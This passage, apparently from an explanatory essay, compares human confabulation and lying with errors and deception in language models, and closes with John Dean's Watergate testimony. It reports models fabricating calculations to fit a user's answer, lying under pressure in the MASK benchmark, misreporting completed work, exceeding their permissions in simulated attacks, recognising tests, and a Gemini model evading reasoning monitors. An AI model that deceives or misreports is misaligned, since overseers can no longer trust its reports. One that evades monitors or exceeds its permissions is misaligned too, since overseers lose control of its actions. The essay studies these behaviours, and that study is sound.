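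Longer explanations can be false too. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4, wrote down 0.8 as the cosine and presented this as a calculation. When the user suggested a different answer, the model's working led to that answer instead. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation it described and kept to the right answer whatever the user suggested.

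### Honest mistake or knowing falsehood?

A model's internal activity might be a better guide than its own account to whether it believes a wrong answer. But the signals researchers have found so far mostly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't show whether the model believes the wrong ones.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in two chat models. They excluded questions that a model had declined to answer, then searched for components that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best component in Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller chat model, scored 0.73 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, this component responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So the model could answer a question even when its activity contained a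 sign of uncertainty.

An outside program could read the signal, but the model may have had no way of using it, so the experiment doesn't show that the model knew better. Doubting an answer is also different from knowing the right one. A witness who says the hat was green, despite a nagging feeling that she never saw it, is overconfident, but she isn't hiding knowledge that it was navy blue.

The errors that Hu and colleagues recorded come closer, because the models had given the deciding facts correctly when asked about them separately. But this behavioural evidence shows only that the models could retrieve the facts, not that they had retrieved them when they chose the wrong scientist. People sometimes fail to recall a name they know well and remember it only later.

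The cosine problem is the clearest case of the three. Tracing showed that the model's working came from the user's suggestion, so its account of a calculation was false, and the network held information that contradicted it. But the researchers couldn't explain why the model used the suggestion. They also chose an artificial problem and had a good idea of what they would find. They left open whether false explanations share an internal pattern that a program could detect. Until someone finds a pattern that holds across different kinds of question, internal evidence can expose particular false accounts but can't sort a model's errors into honest mistakes and lies.

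### Reasoning and memory tests made for people

Researchers have also given models psychological tests designed for people. *Language models and psychological sciences*, a 2023 review, describes tests of Chinchilla, a Google model. One was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People find the task hard when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but much easier when the rule is a familiar social one, such as a minimum drinking age. Chinchilla also did much better with concrete rules. Like people, it tended to accept an argument with a believable conclusion whether or not the logic was sound.

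Such likenesses can disappear as models improve. Before ChatGPT, larger models gave the tempting wrong answer to problems like the bat-and-ball problem more often than smaller ones did. But ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 mostly gave the right answers, even when researchers prevented them from writing out intermediate steps. The later models may have reasoned better, or their training text may have included more discussions of these well-known problems.

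Language models still get some less familiar trick questions wrong. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, in which the tempting choice can't achieve the stated goal. The DeepSeek model chose wrongly on 36.4% of them, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. Each question contained the constraint that ruled out the tempting choice, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the errors.

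Memory tests are harder to transfer to models, because a conversation keeps the material that a person would have to remember. A model given a DRM list still has the list in its input when it answers, like a person holding it in her hand. If the model avoids "sleep", this may only show that it can reread the list. The best-known lists also appear in published papers, so a model may have learned about the trick as well as the words.

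Tests of choice blindness have the opposite problem. To swap a model's choice, an experimenter would edit the conversation so that the model appeared to have picked the other face. But the conversation is normally the model's only record of its choice, so it has no separate memory that could reveal the swap, as a person does. It could only judge the faces again and notice that it now prefers the other one. A model that defended the swapped choice would therefore behave like Johansson's participants, who failed to notice a conflict with their own memory, without necessarily making the same error.

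The misinformation test has a similar difficulty. A false detail in a conversation can influence a model's answers while the detail is in the input, but reading it doesn't alter the network, so it has no influence on a new conversation that doesn't include it. The students in Loftus and Palmer's experiment, by contrast, still showed the effect of the word "smashed" a week later.

Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, proposed a test that avoids part of the problem. It is inspired by the DRM task but asks about things people learned long ago, using ambiguous or misleading cues that they have to check before answering. Models would get a parallel set of prompts. This is a fairer comparison because a fact from training isn't in the model's input. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more when a prompt is vague, but their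 paper presents a plan and has no results.

For *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar wrote prompts designed to make Llama 3.1 8B confabulate. Some contained a false assumption, some required more precision than the model could give, and some were meant to persuade it of a false memory. Three students read the 608 responses and classed 359 (59%) as confabulated. Confabulation was more common when the model had no earlier conversation to draw on.

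The 59% figure is for a small model given prompts built to trip it up, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The students also counted any response that presented unsupported or misleading information as fact, which is a much wider category than confabulation in people. They didn't always agree, either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single student's judgement was about 0.61, and the reliability of all three together was 0.82.

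### Chatbots on the psychiatrist's couch

Models can also recognise a test and change their answers. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), researchers treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy patients for up to four weeks. They asked about the models' early history, relationships and fears, then gave them standard questionnaires for psychiatric symptoms. When the questions came one at a time, the models could score above the thresholds for several disorders at once. When given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok, but not Gemini, often recognised it and gave answers that indicated few symptoms.

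Grok and especially Gemini also told coherent stories about their own past. The answers can't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that such sessions "reveal internal conflict". People also play down symptoms on questionnaires, but researchers can check their answers with people who know them. A model has no memory of being trained. Its training text includes a great deal about how developers train models and how patients talk to therapists, which is enough to produce a consistent story. If the story is false and the model has no contrary belief, the story fits the definition of confabulation quite well.

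In June 2026, press reports compared ChatGPT's errors with those of confabulating patients. The reports were based on *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article in which researchers in Groningen compared published findings about patients and models. They argue for a likeness but add no new measurement of it, because they didn't test ChatGPT against patients.

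The researchers argue that both people and models go along with misleading questions. Both may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. A model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism may accept the false premise and offer an explanation. The researchers also describe an "editor" in the human mind that checks whether a memory fits with other memories and with the task, and they attribute confabulation to a failure of this editor. They argue that models have no built-in check of this kind.

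That last claim is too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and this is a check, though a crude one that tests for familiarity. De Boer and colleagues themselves acknowledge that recent models show some limited self-monitoring. They also make clear that the similarity is in behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are very different.

The essayist Robin Sloan describes one of those differences in *Knowledge and memory* (2025). He asks why he, unlike Claude, doesn't invent commands in the programming language Ruby. When he searches his memory for a command that doesn't exist, he finds no trace of having learned it. He can't say when he learned most of the real ones, but they come with a kind of "tag". He thinks models have no such tag because they have no experiences to attach it to. The known-name signals are perhaps the nearest thing they have. These signals can indicate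 that something is familiar, but not where it came from, which is the information people need for source monitoring.

| | Confabulating patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent answers that fill a gap | Yes | Yes |
| True material in the wrong place | Often, such as an old job moved to last year | Sometimes, such as a real paper with the wrong author |
| Checking before answering | Impaired | Weak, and often based on familiarity |
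| Influence of leading questions | Yes | Yes |
| Events lived through | Yes, and memories of them often supply the content | None |
| Cause | Brain damage or disease | Training to predict text, and scoring that rewards answers over "I don't know" |

The differences in the last two rows limit what doctors and developers can learn from each other. Patients such as C have lost an ability, which some of them recover, whereas a model that guesses hasn't lost anything. Developers can often reduce its guessing by changing what they reward.

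### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for perceiving something that isn't there, and a chatbot answering a typed question perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, questioned the word for this reason and looked to neuroanatomy for a better metaphor. They linked confabulation to weak monitoring by the right half of the brain, which lets the left half produce fluent stories that don't fit the situation. De Boer and colleagues also prefer "confabulation" for chatbots, but would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs such as Whisper, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, particularly during silence or unclear speech.

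"Confabulation" fits only some of a chatbot's false statements. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that a model learned from false training text, because the model is then misinformed. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude lies and systematic reasoning errors, and restrict the word to answers that are wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it similarly, for answers a model gives without enough knowledge to support them. This differs from the clinical meaning, under which a patient who describes the same imaginary job every day is still confabulating. A model that repeats the same false answer ten times would not be, by Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

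Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both the wrong words, because they suggest a system that tries to report the truth and sometimes fails. They prefer "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He distinguished the liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT is designed to produce text that looks like human writing, and that it is as indifferent to the truth when it is right as when it is wrong.

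The imaginary calculator is a good example of this. But complete indifference is hard to reconcile with the experiments on familiar names, in which a model's answer depended on whether it had relevant information. A defender could reply that these signals track familiarity, not truth, and that a model declines only because its training rewarded declining. Settling that requires deciding what it would mean for a model to care about the truth. The word also has a practical drawback, because if everything a chatbot says is bullshit, including its true statements, the term can't be used to pick out the false ones.

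"Hallucination" is a poor metaphor but a workable label for any plausible false statement by a model, as long as nobody takes it as an explanation. "Confabulation" is a better word for false statements that fill a gap in what the model knows, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It doesn't fit a myth about cracking knuckles that a model learned from people who believed it.

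## Tests of deliberate deception in people and language models

More intelligent people may tell slightly more convincing lies, but it is less clear that they lie more often. Among language models released up to early 2025, larger ones had more factual knowledge than smaller ones but were no more honest.

### What a liar has to do

The witness who says "green" to protect his friend has more to do than the witnesses who say it by mistake. A witness who misremembers only has to report what comes to mind. The liar has to keep "navy blue" in mind without saying it, choose a colour the officer will believe, and give the same answer next week. He also has to guess what the officer already knows, since another witness may have described the hat.

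Lying draws on what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Much of the rest of the mental work involves executive functions. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023) describes one account of this work, the activation-decision-construction model. A question first brings the true answer to mind. The person then decides whether to lie and, if so, constructs a false answer while holding back the true one. This requires working memory to keep track of both versions, inhibition to suppress the truth, and switching between the two, because most lies are part of a story that is otherwise true.

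Experiments give some support to the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. People take longer to answer with a lie than with the truth, and extra mental work can make liars easier to catch. In one experiment, police officers listened to true and false accounts of a staged crime. When the speakers had to recount events in reverse order, the officers could tell true accounts from false ones up to 87% of the time. Across 247 samples in other research, people averaged 54%, which is barely better than guessing.

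In many such experiments, people lie because the experimenter tells them to, so the results measure the effort of producing a lie and provide little evidence about why people choose to tell one. The effort must also vary with the lie, since people may recall a well-rehearsed alibi faster than a truth they have half forgotten.

### How children learn to lie

In a common test of children's lying, a child gets a chance to peek at something forbidden, and an adult later asks whether they peeked. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, 80 primary-school children peeked at least once, and 68 of them (85%) lied about it.

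Two meta-analyses compared children's lying with their mental abilities. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021), by Liyang Sai and colleagues, covered 5,099 people aged 2 to 19. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (2021), by Lee and Imuta, covered 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 from 14 cultures.

| Meta-analysis | Ability | Correlation with lying | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
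| Sai and colleagues | Executive function | 0.13 | 2% |
| Sai and colleagues | Theory of mind | 0.17 | 3% |
| Lee and Imuta | Theory of mind | 0.23 | 5% |

(The last column is calculated from the correlations.)

Executive function and theory of mind are related to children's lying, but only weakly, and the relationships are stronger for maintaining a lie than for telling it in the first place. A child who denies peeking and then names the hidden toy has lied but hasn't maintained the lie. Sai and colleagues found that executive function was more strongly related to maintaining lies than to telling them initially. Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was most strongly related to maintaining lies and least strongly related to lies that children told spontaneously. These abilities therefore seem to affect how well children lie more than whether they try to.

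Age could produce some of these correlations, because older children do better on most tests of ability and may lie more for other reasons. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were just under four. Inhibitory control predicted how the children's lying developed, as did understanding what other people want and what they are in a position to know. Working memory and understanding that other people can hold false beliefs did not predict it. The false-belief result is hard to reconcile with the theory, since a liar is trying to create a false belief.

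In another experiment, described in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 109 children aged three to five in a hide-and-seek game where a lie would help someone else. Older children told more of these lies, and this time so did children who better understood false beliefs. The evidence that ability in general helps children lie is therefore better than the evidence that any one component does.

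Training experiments can come closer to showing a cause. Ding and colleagues (2015) gave theory-of-mind training to children who had been honest in a hide-and-seek game, and the children began to lie about where a sticker was. But players win hide-and-seek by deceiving the other player, so the children may have learned a game strategy without becoming less honest elsewhere.

In the study of children who peeked, one theory-of-mind score went with less lying and another with more. This exception does not seem reliable, because only 12 of the 80 children told the truth and the researchers estimated the effects of many factors at once. One estimate implied that being bilingual multiplied the odds of lying by about 1,000, which suggests that the analysis had too little data.

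### Deception in monkeys and apes

Other primates can mislead each other, although they can't make false statements. For example, an animal might ignore food until a rival has left. Researchers call this tactical deception.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared how often 18 primate species deceive (National Geographic, *Machiavellian Monkeys*). They used records that experts had collected over years of observing primates (University of St Andrews, *Monkeying around*, 2004). Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in monkeys and apes, deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the animals' group made a significant difference.

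Byrne and Corp adjusted for the fact that scientists have watched some species much more than others, which would otherwise make the best-studied species seem the most deceitful. An earlier comparison, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, made a similar adjustment and found high rates of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees, but no recorded cases in strepsirrhines, the group that includes lemurs.

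Adjusting for hours of observation doesn't remove every problem. A scientist who thinks chimpanzees are clever may interpret a chimpanzee's behavior as a trick but the same behavior in a lemur as an accident. Brain size may also not be the only cause of the differences. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* uses a mathematical model to argue that animals have more to gain from misleading others that cooperate only with partners who seem trustworthy. The model predicts that species which cooperate in more ways will deceive more, and a comparison using the same kind of records supported this.

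A difference between species is also weak evidence about individuals. Chimpanzees deceive more than lemurs do, but the cleverest chimpanzee in a group isn't necessarily the most deceitful.

### Whether intelligent adults lie more convincingly

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues studied individual differences in 400 Polish adults. Each person first gave their views on topics such as compulsory vaccination and whether God exists. On one topic, they argued aloud for both their real opinion and the opposite one, with no time to prepare. On another, they did the same in writing. They then completed Raven's matrices and other tests of ability. Three people read each statement or its transcript and judged whether it was sincere.

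The readers correctly identified 56% of the spoken lies and 50% of the written ones. People with higher Raven's scores told more convincing spoken lies, but the scores explained only about 3% of the variation. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who solved 15 of the 36 puzzles would convince at least two of the three readers about 38% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who solved 25. Adding verbal fluency, working memory and task switching did not improve the predictions.

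Intelligence had no reliable effect on written lies. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues suggest that this is because people who have time to plan and edit don't need to think as quickly. This is plausible, but their results are weak evidence for it because the estimated effect was 0.03 for written lies and 0.05 for spoken ones, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

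The more intelligent speakers may also have been more persuasive in general. The statements that readers believed were on average almost 60% longer than the ones they doubted, and more complex, whether or not they were true. Someone who can talk at length about vaccination will sound sincere arguing for either side. The readers never heard the speakers' voices or saw their faces, and nobody suffered if a lie failed, so we can learn little from the experiment about lying to a suspicious spouse or a detective.

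Earlier results were mixed. In a study of 55 people who told two true stories about themselves and one false one, intelligence was unrelated to how many listeners they fooled. In another, more intelligent people were better at faking answers to a personality questionnaire to suit an employer. A small effect of intelligence on some kinds of lie would fit all these results.

In *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), Turpin and colleagues studied the related skill of making up plausible nonsense. In two studies with 1,017 people in total, they asked participants to explain concepts, including invented ones such as "subjunctive scaling". Other people rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations seemed. In the first study, people whose nonsense was rated higher also did better on a vocabulary test and Raven's matrices, though The NESS (2021), a sceptics' society,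 describes the correlation as modest.

Producing nonsense is not quite lying, although *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* explains that Frankfurt's bullshitter does want his audience to think he is speaking sincerely. In the experiment, the researchers had asked for convincing explanations, so the participants weren't deceiving them. The study measured a talent for improvising explanations, which both a dishonest person and an honest teacher could use.

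### Able to lie, or inclined to lie

Socrates argued in the *Lesser Hippias* that the person who knows the answer is best able to lie about it. That ability could also make people more inclined to lie. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues describe a theory in which people lie when honesty would cause problems and a lie looks like an easy way out. The theory implies that more intelligent people lie more often, because they find lying easier.

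The evidence does not clearly show that more intelligent people deceive more often. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*, reports that the people in Turpin's research who were good at producing nonsense did not necessarily produce it often. Ruffle and Tobol (2017) had Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number, with more time off for higher numbers. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a group that reports a much higher average almost certainly includes some liars. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test reported more honestly on average.

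Cheating on a die roll takes no skill, so it is a good test of willingness to cheat. But it measures only one kind of dishonesty, for a small reward and with no risk of exposure. Intelligence test scores also correlate with education and family background, so intelligence may not be what made the soldiers more honest. More intelligent people could also cheat more when success depends on telling a complicated story. The two findings would be compatible, because someone can be good at lying but rarely lie.

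### When a lie changes the liar's memory

Lying can also produce honest errors later. In experiments by Maria Zaragoza and colleagues, people watched a film clip, and an interviewer then asked them about things that hadn't happened in it. The interviewer insisted on an answer, so they had to make something up. In later tests, some remembered their inventions as part of the film. This was more common when the interviewer had told them that an invented answer was correct.

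Source monitoring can explain this in the same way it explains suggested memories, because inventing a convincing detail involves imagining it. The witnesses in these experiments weren't exactly lying, since the interviewer had forced them to guess. A deliberate liar has more reason to remember that the detail is false, but someone who tells the same story for years also rehearses it many times.

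In research by Henry Otgaar and colleagues, people who falsely denied details to an interviewer were later more likely to forget having discussed those details. Denying the details seems to have less effect on their memory of the original event. So a witness who first denies seeing a hat and later tells the truth may sincerely give a wrong account of the earlier interview.

Because of these effects, investigators can't always tell whether a false statement was a lie by asking the speaker about it years later. A person's belief can change after the lie, so the result depends on when investigators measure it.

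### How the MASK benchmark tests for lies

The MASK benchmark measures a language model's beliefs and its statements at about the same time. It contains more than 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of them and kept the rest private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

Each example concerns a statement with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then has three steps:

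1. **Find the belief.** The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no questions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
2. **Apply pressure.** The model also receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. In the poverty example, this could be a request to write a press statement for a group that would benefit from a lower figure.
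3. **Compare.** Another language model reads each response and records which answer it gives, if any. A program then compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

The possible results for the poverty question are:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
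| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | Not a lie | Accurate |
| No consistent answer | Either | Not a lie | No belief |

In the fourth row, the model lies by saying something true, like the prisoner in Sartre's story, except that the model states the direct opposite of its measured belief. The marking model uses a strict definition of a statement, which includes "all scientific evidence indicates" but excludes "some people say". When the researchers marked 150 examples by hand, the automatic results matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

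The pressure takes several forms, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sets out:

| Kind of prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Known facts | Whether the model will misstate a well-documented fact when the situation favours it |
| Facts supplied in the prompt | Whether the model will give a user a false account after privately receiving the true one |
| Doubling down | Whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told |
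| Fabricated statistics | Whether the model will invent or alter figures |
| Continuations | Whether the model will carry on a draft that contains falsehoods |
| Disinformation | Whether the model will write misinformation on request |

Ren and colleagues left out prompts that presented supposed new evidence, because these could change what the model believes. They also avoided silly requests, such as asking the model to say the Moon is made of cheese. The benchmark counts only false statements, so a model can mislead by leaving something out and still count as honest.

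### Larger models knew more but were not more honest

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and reported how often some of the best known ones lied:

| Model | Developer | Examples on which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 43.5% |
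| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 63.0% |

None of these models was clearly honest on more than 46% of the examples. The remaining cases include evasions, refusals and questions on which a model had no consistent belief. The percentages describe behaviour under pressure, not how often a chatbot lies in ordinary use.

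The researchers compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but lower honesty scores (rank correlation −0.60). This is the most direct evidence that greater capability does not make language models more honest.

The negative correlation could arise even if larger models are no more inclined to lie. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model can't lie about a question on which it has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure. The small model will lie on 25% of the questions and the large one on 45%. Small models may also be worse at following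 a complicated prompt, which could make them look honest.

Training after the base model seems to affect how often a model lies at least as much as scale does. DeepSeek-R1 lied less often than DeepSeek-V3, and the two Claude models lied less often than most of the others. Ren and colleagues likewise attribute high honesty scores to developers' choices in design and later training. In another experiment, they asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 when the researchers counted every example. The correlation doesn't explain where that preference came from.

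All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Later models could be more or less honest, because developers have since changed their training methods.

### Whether the models are really lying

Many of the prompts push a model to write something false, so its answer may be closer to acting or ghostwriting than to lying. A person who hires a copywriter to write a false press statement isn't deceived by it, though the copywriter may share the blame if the public is deceived. Ren and colleagues chose realistic tasks for this reason, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the model intends to mislead.

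The objection is stronger when a model writes disinformation on request, because the user wants the text and knows it is false. It is weaker when a model privately receives the facts and then gives a user a different account. The model is then misleading the person it is talking to, which is much closer to the traditional definition of a lie, even if a company's instructions encouraged it.

As a check, the researchers removed the pressure on GPT-4o, for example by taking it out of the role it was playing, and asked it whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had marked as honest or dishonest. So the model could usually recognise afterwards that its statement conflicted with what it would otherwise say. This doesn't establish that it noticed the conflict while writing, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and fail to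 use the same fact elsewhere, as Hu and colleagues' experiment with pairs of scientists showed.

Some people doubt that language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues use the word for a consistent answer that also guides related answers. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should say so when asked, and should give directions to Paris when someone wants to travel to the capital. Ren and colleagues cite research that found an internal record of the board in a model trained on the game Othello. Such evidence makes "belief" a reasonable term for what the benchmark measures, but it doesn't settle whether models believe things the way people do. A consistent answer could also be a phrase the model repeats without using it for anything else. The indirect questions reduce that risk, but only for yes-or-no questions. The signals for known and unknown names inside a model don't settle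 the matter either, because they indicate only whether something is familiar.

### Training models to lie less

Ren and colleagues also tried two simple ways to make older Llama 2 models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of the 7-billion-parameter model by 12.2% and that of the 13-billion-parameter model by 8.8%. They also trained the models to shift their internal activity towards the pattern it has when they are told to be honest, which raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. Both models still lied with either method.

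In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied covert behaviour such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written rules against such behaviour before acting. The training greatly reduced covert actions in tests that differed from the training examples, but did not eliminate them. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which may account for some of the improvement.

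OpenAI has also trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession", a separate report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. The training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer. The model usually confessed when it had broken an instruction. The method aims to expose bad behaviour rather than prevent it. It depends on the model recognising what it did, so it would not reveal a sincere error, such as a model's mistaken description of how it added two numbers.

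### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by having people write the prompts, because names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" make a situation look invented. ChatGPT and Grok gave healthier answers when they received a whole psychiatric questionnaire, so recognition can affect results.

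Models' awareness of being tested seems to be a growing problem. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and notes that the model is much more aware of being in a test. The evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. In one case, Argon reasoned that if it took a forbidden step, it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well for this reason might behave differently if it thought nobody would write about it.

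The same review reports that Argon can often avoid detection by programs that read its reasoning, but that this makes it worse at hard tasks. People have a similar difficulty when they have to tell a story in reverse order, because concealment and demanding work compete for the same mental resources. If so, a more capable model may have more resources left for concealment. Google could not rule out that, without safeguards, Argon was approaching the level at which a model might undermine human oversight. That judgement is about Argon's ability, and the lower hallucination rates Google reports for Argon don't show whether it would use that ability.

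Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. The institute cautioned that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. A model might think an attack is harmless if the targets aren't real, much as people lie freely in a game.

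Astra sometimes deceived simulated software developers during these attacks, but the percentages measure completed attacks, not lies. They are evidence that the newer model exceeded its instructions more often, but weaker evidence that it was less honest.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do, so deception was only part of the reason for the decision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

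Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. OpenAI found it hard to train a model both to persist through obstacles and to stay within its permissions. Greater persistence might also lead to more misreporting if a model learns that a finished task earns a reward, but this is a guess about the cause.

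The public evidence is limited. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. Without published rates, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how large the difference was or how often the model misled its users.

A false report of completed work is not always a lie. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it hadn't used, probably without believing that its account was false. By contrast, an agent that says it ran a check it skipped could have consulted the record of its actions if that record was still in its input. But it may have overlooked the record or filled in what usually happens. To establish a lie, a test would have to show that the model gives the correct account when it has no reason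 to give a false one, as MASK does for facts.

OpenAI plans to investigate the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI evidently expects to make the model more honest without making it less capable. If a later version built on the same base model reports its work accurately, that will be good evidence that the dishonesty came from post-training.

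## Records from real life: witnesses, courts and deployed assistants

John Dean, a White House lawyer with a reputation for total recall, gave sworn accounts of conversations with President Nixon that tape recordings later contradicted, though he was right about the crime they were discussing. More recently, judges have caught lawyers citing cases that chatbots invented. In both situations, somebody could check the statements against a record, which is rare outside the laboratory.

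### John Dean and the tapes

In June 1972, police arrested five men in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. They had planned to tap the telephones to help Nixon's re-election campaign, and White House officials tried to hide their own involvement. Dean, the president's counsel, was central to the cover-up. A year later he described it to a Senate committee, starting with a 245-page statement that covered dozens of meetings. He had no diary, so he went through newspaper clippings and tried to recall what he had been doing when each story appeared. He told the senators that he had a good memory and hadn't had to work very hard as a student.

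The committee then discovered that Nixon had been recording the conversations in his office. In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. The first was on 15 September 1972, when a grand jury had just indicted the five burglars and only two other men, so the cover-up seemed to have worked.

| What Dean swore | What the transcript shows |
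|---|---|
| Nixon asked him to sit down | No such words, though Nixon may have gestured |
| Nixon said that Robert Haldeman, his chief of staff, had kept him posted on Dean's work | Nixon didn't say this |
| Nixon began by telling Dean he had done a good job | Nixon praised him only later, in words Dean didn't recall |
| Dean warned that the matter might unravel one day | Dean predicted that nothing would "come crashing down" |
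| Nixon said the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had told him about bugging in the 1968 campaign | Nixon raised the bugging, but Dean brought up Hoover |

Dean got the gist of the conversation wrong as well as the words. Neisser thought Dean was remembering the meeting as it should have gone, with Nixon full of praise and Dean showing great foresight.

Neisser did not think Dean was lying, because the real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described. Dean also admitted some uncertainty, telling Senator Baker that he couldn't recall whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. But Baker kept asking for exact words, and Dean eventually gave him some. He said that his wording of one compliment was close to Nixon's exact language, and he insisted that he had used the word "contained", which appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspected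 that the cross-examination made Dean more believable overall.

The argument that Dean was honest is convincing for his account of Nixon's words, but less so for his claim that he warned the president. Dean had an obvious reason to make that claim, and Neisser allows that Dean may have deliberately misrepresented his own predictions.

Dean had a better memory of the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he spent about an hour alone with Nixon and told him how serious the situation had become. He recalled the gist of that hour well, including his own remark about a cancer on the presidency. He had prepared what he would tell Nixon and probably went over it again afterwards. Haldeman then joined them for another 45 minutes, which Dean almost completely forgot.

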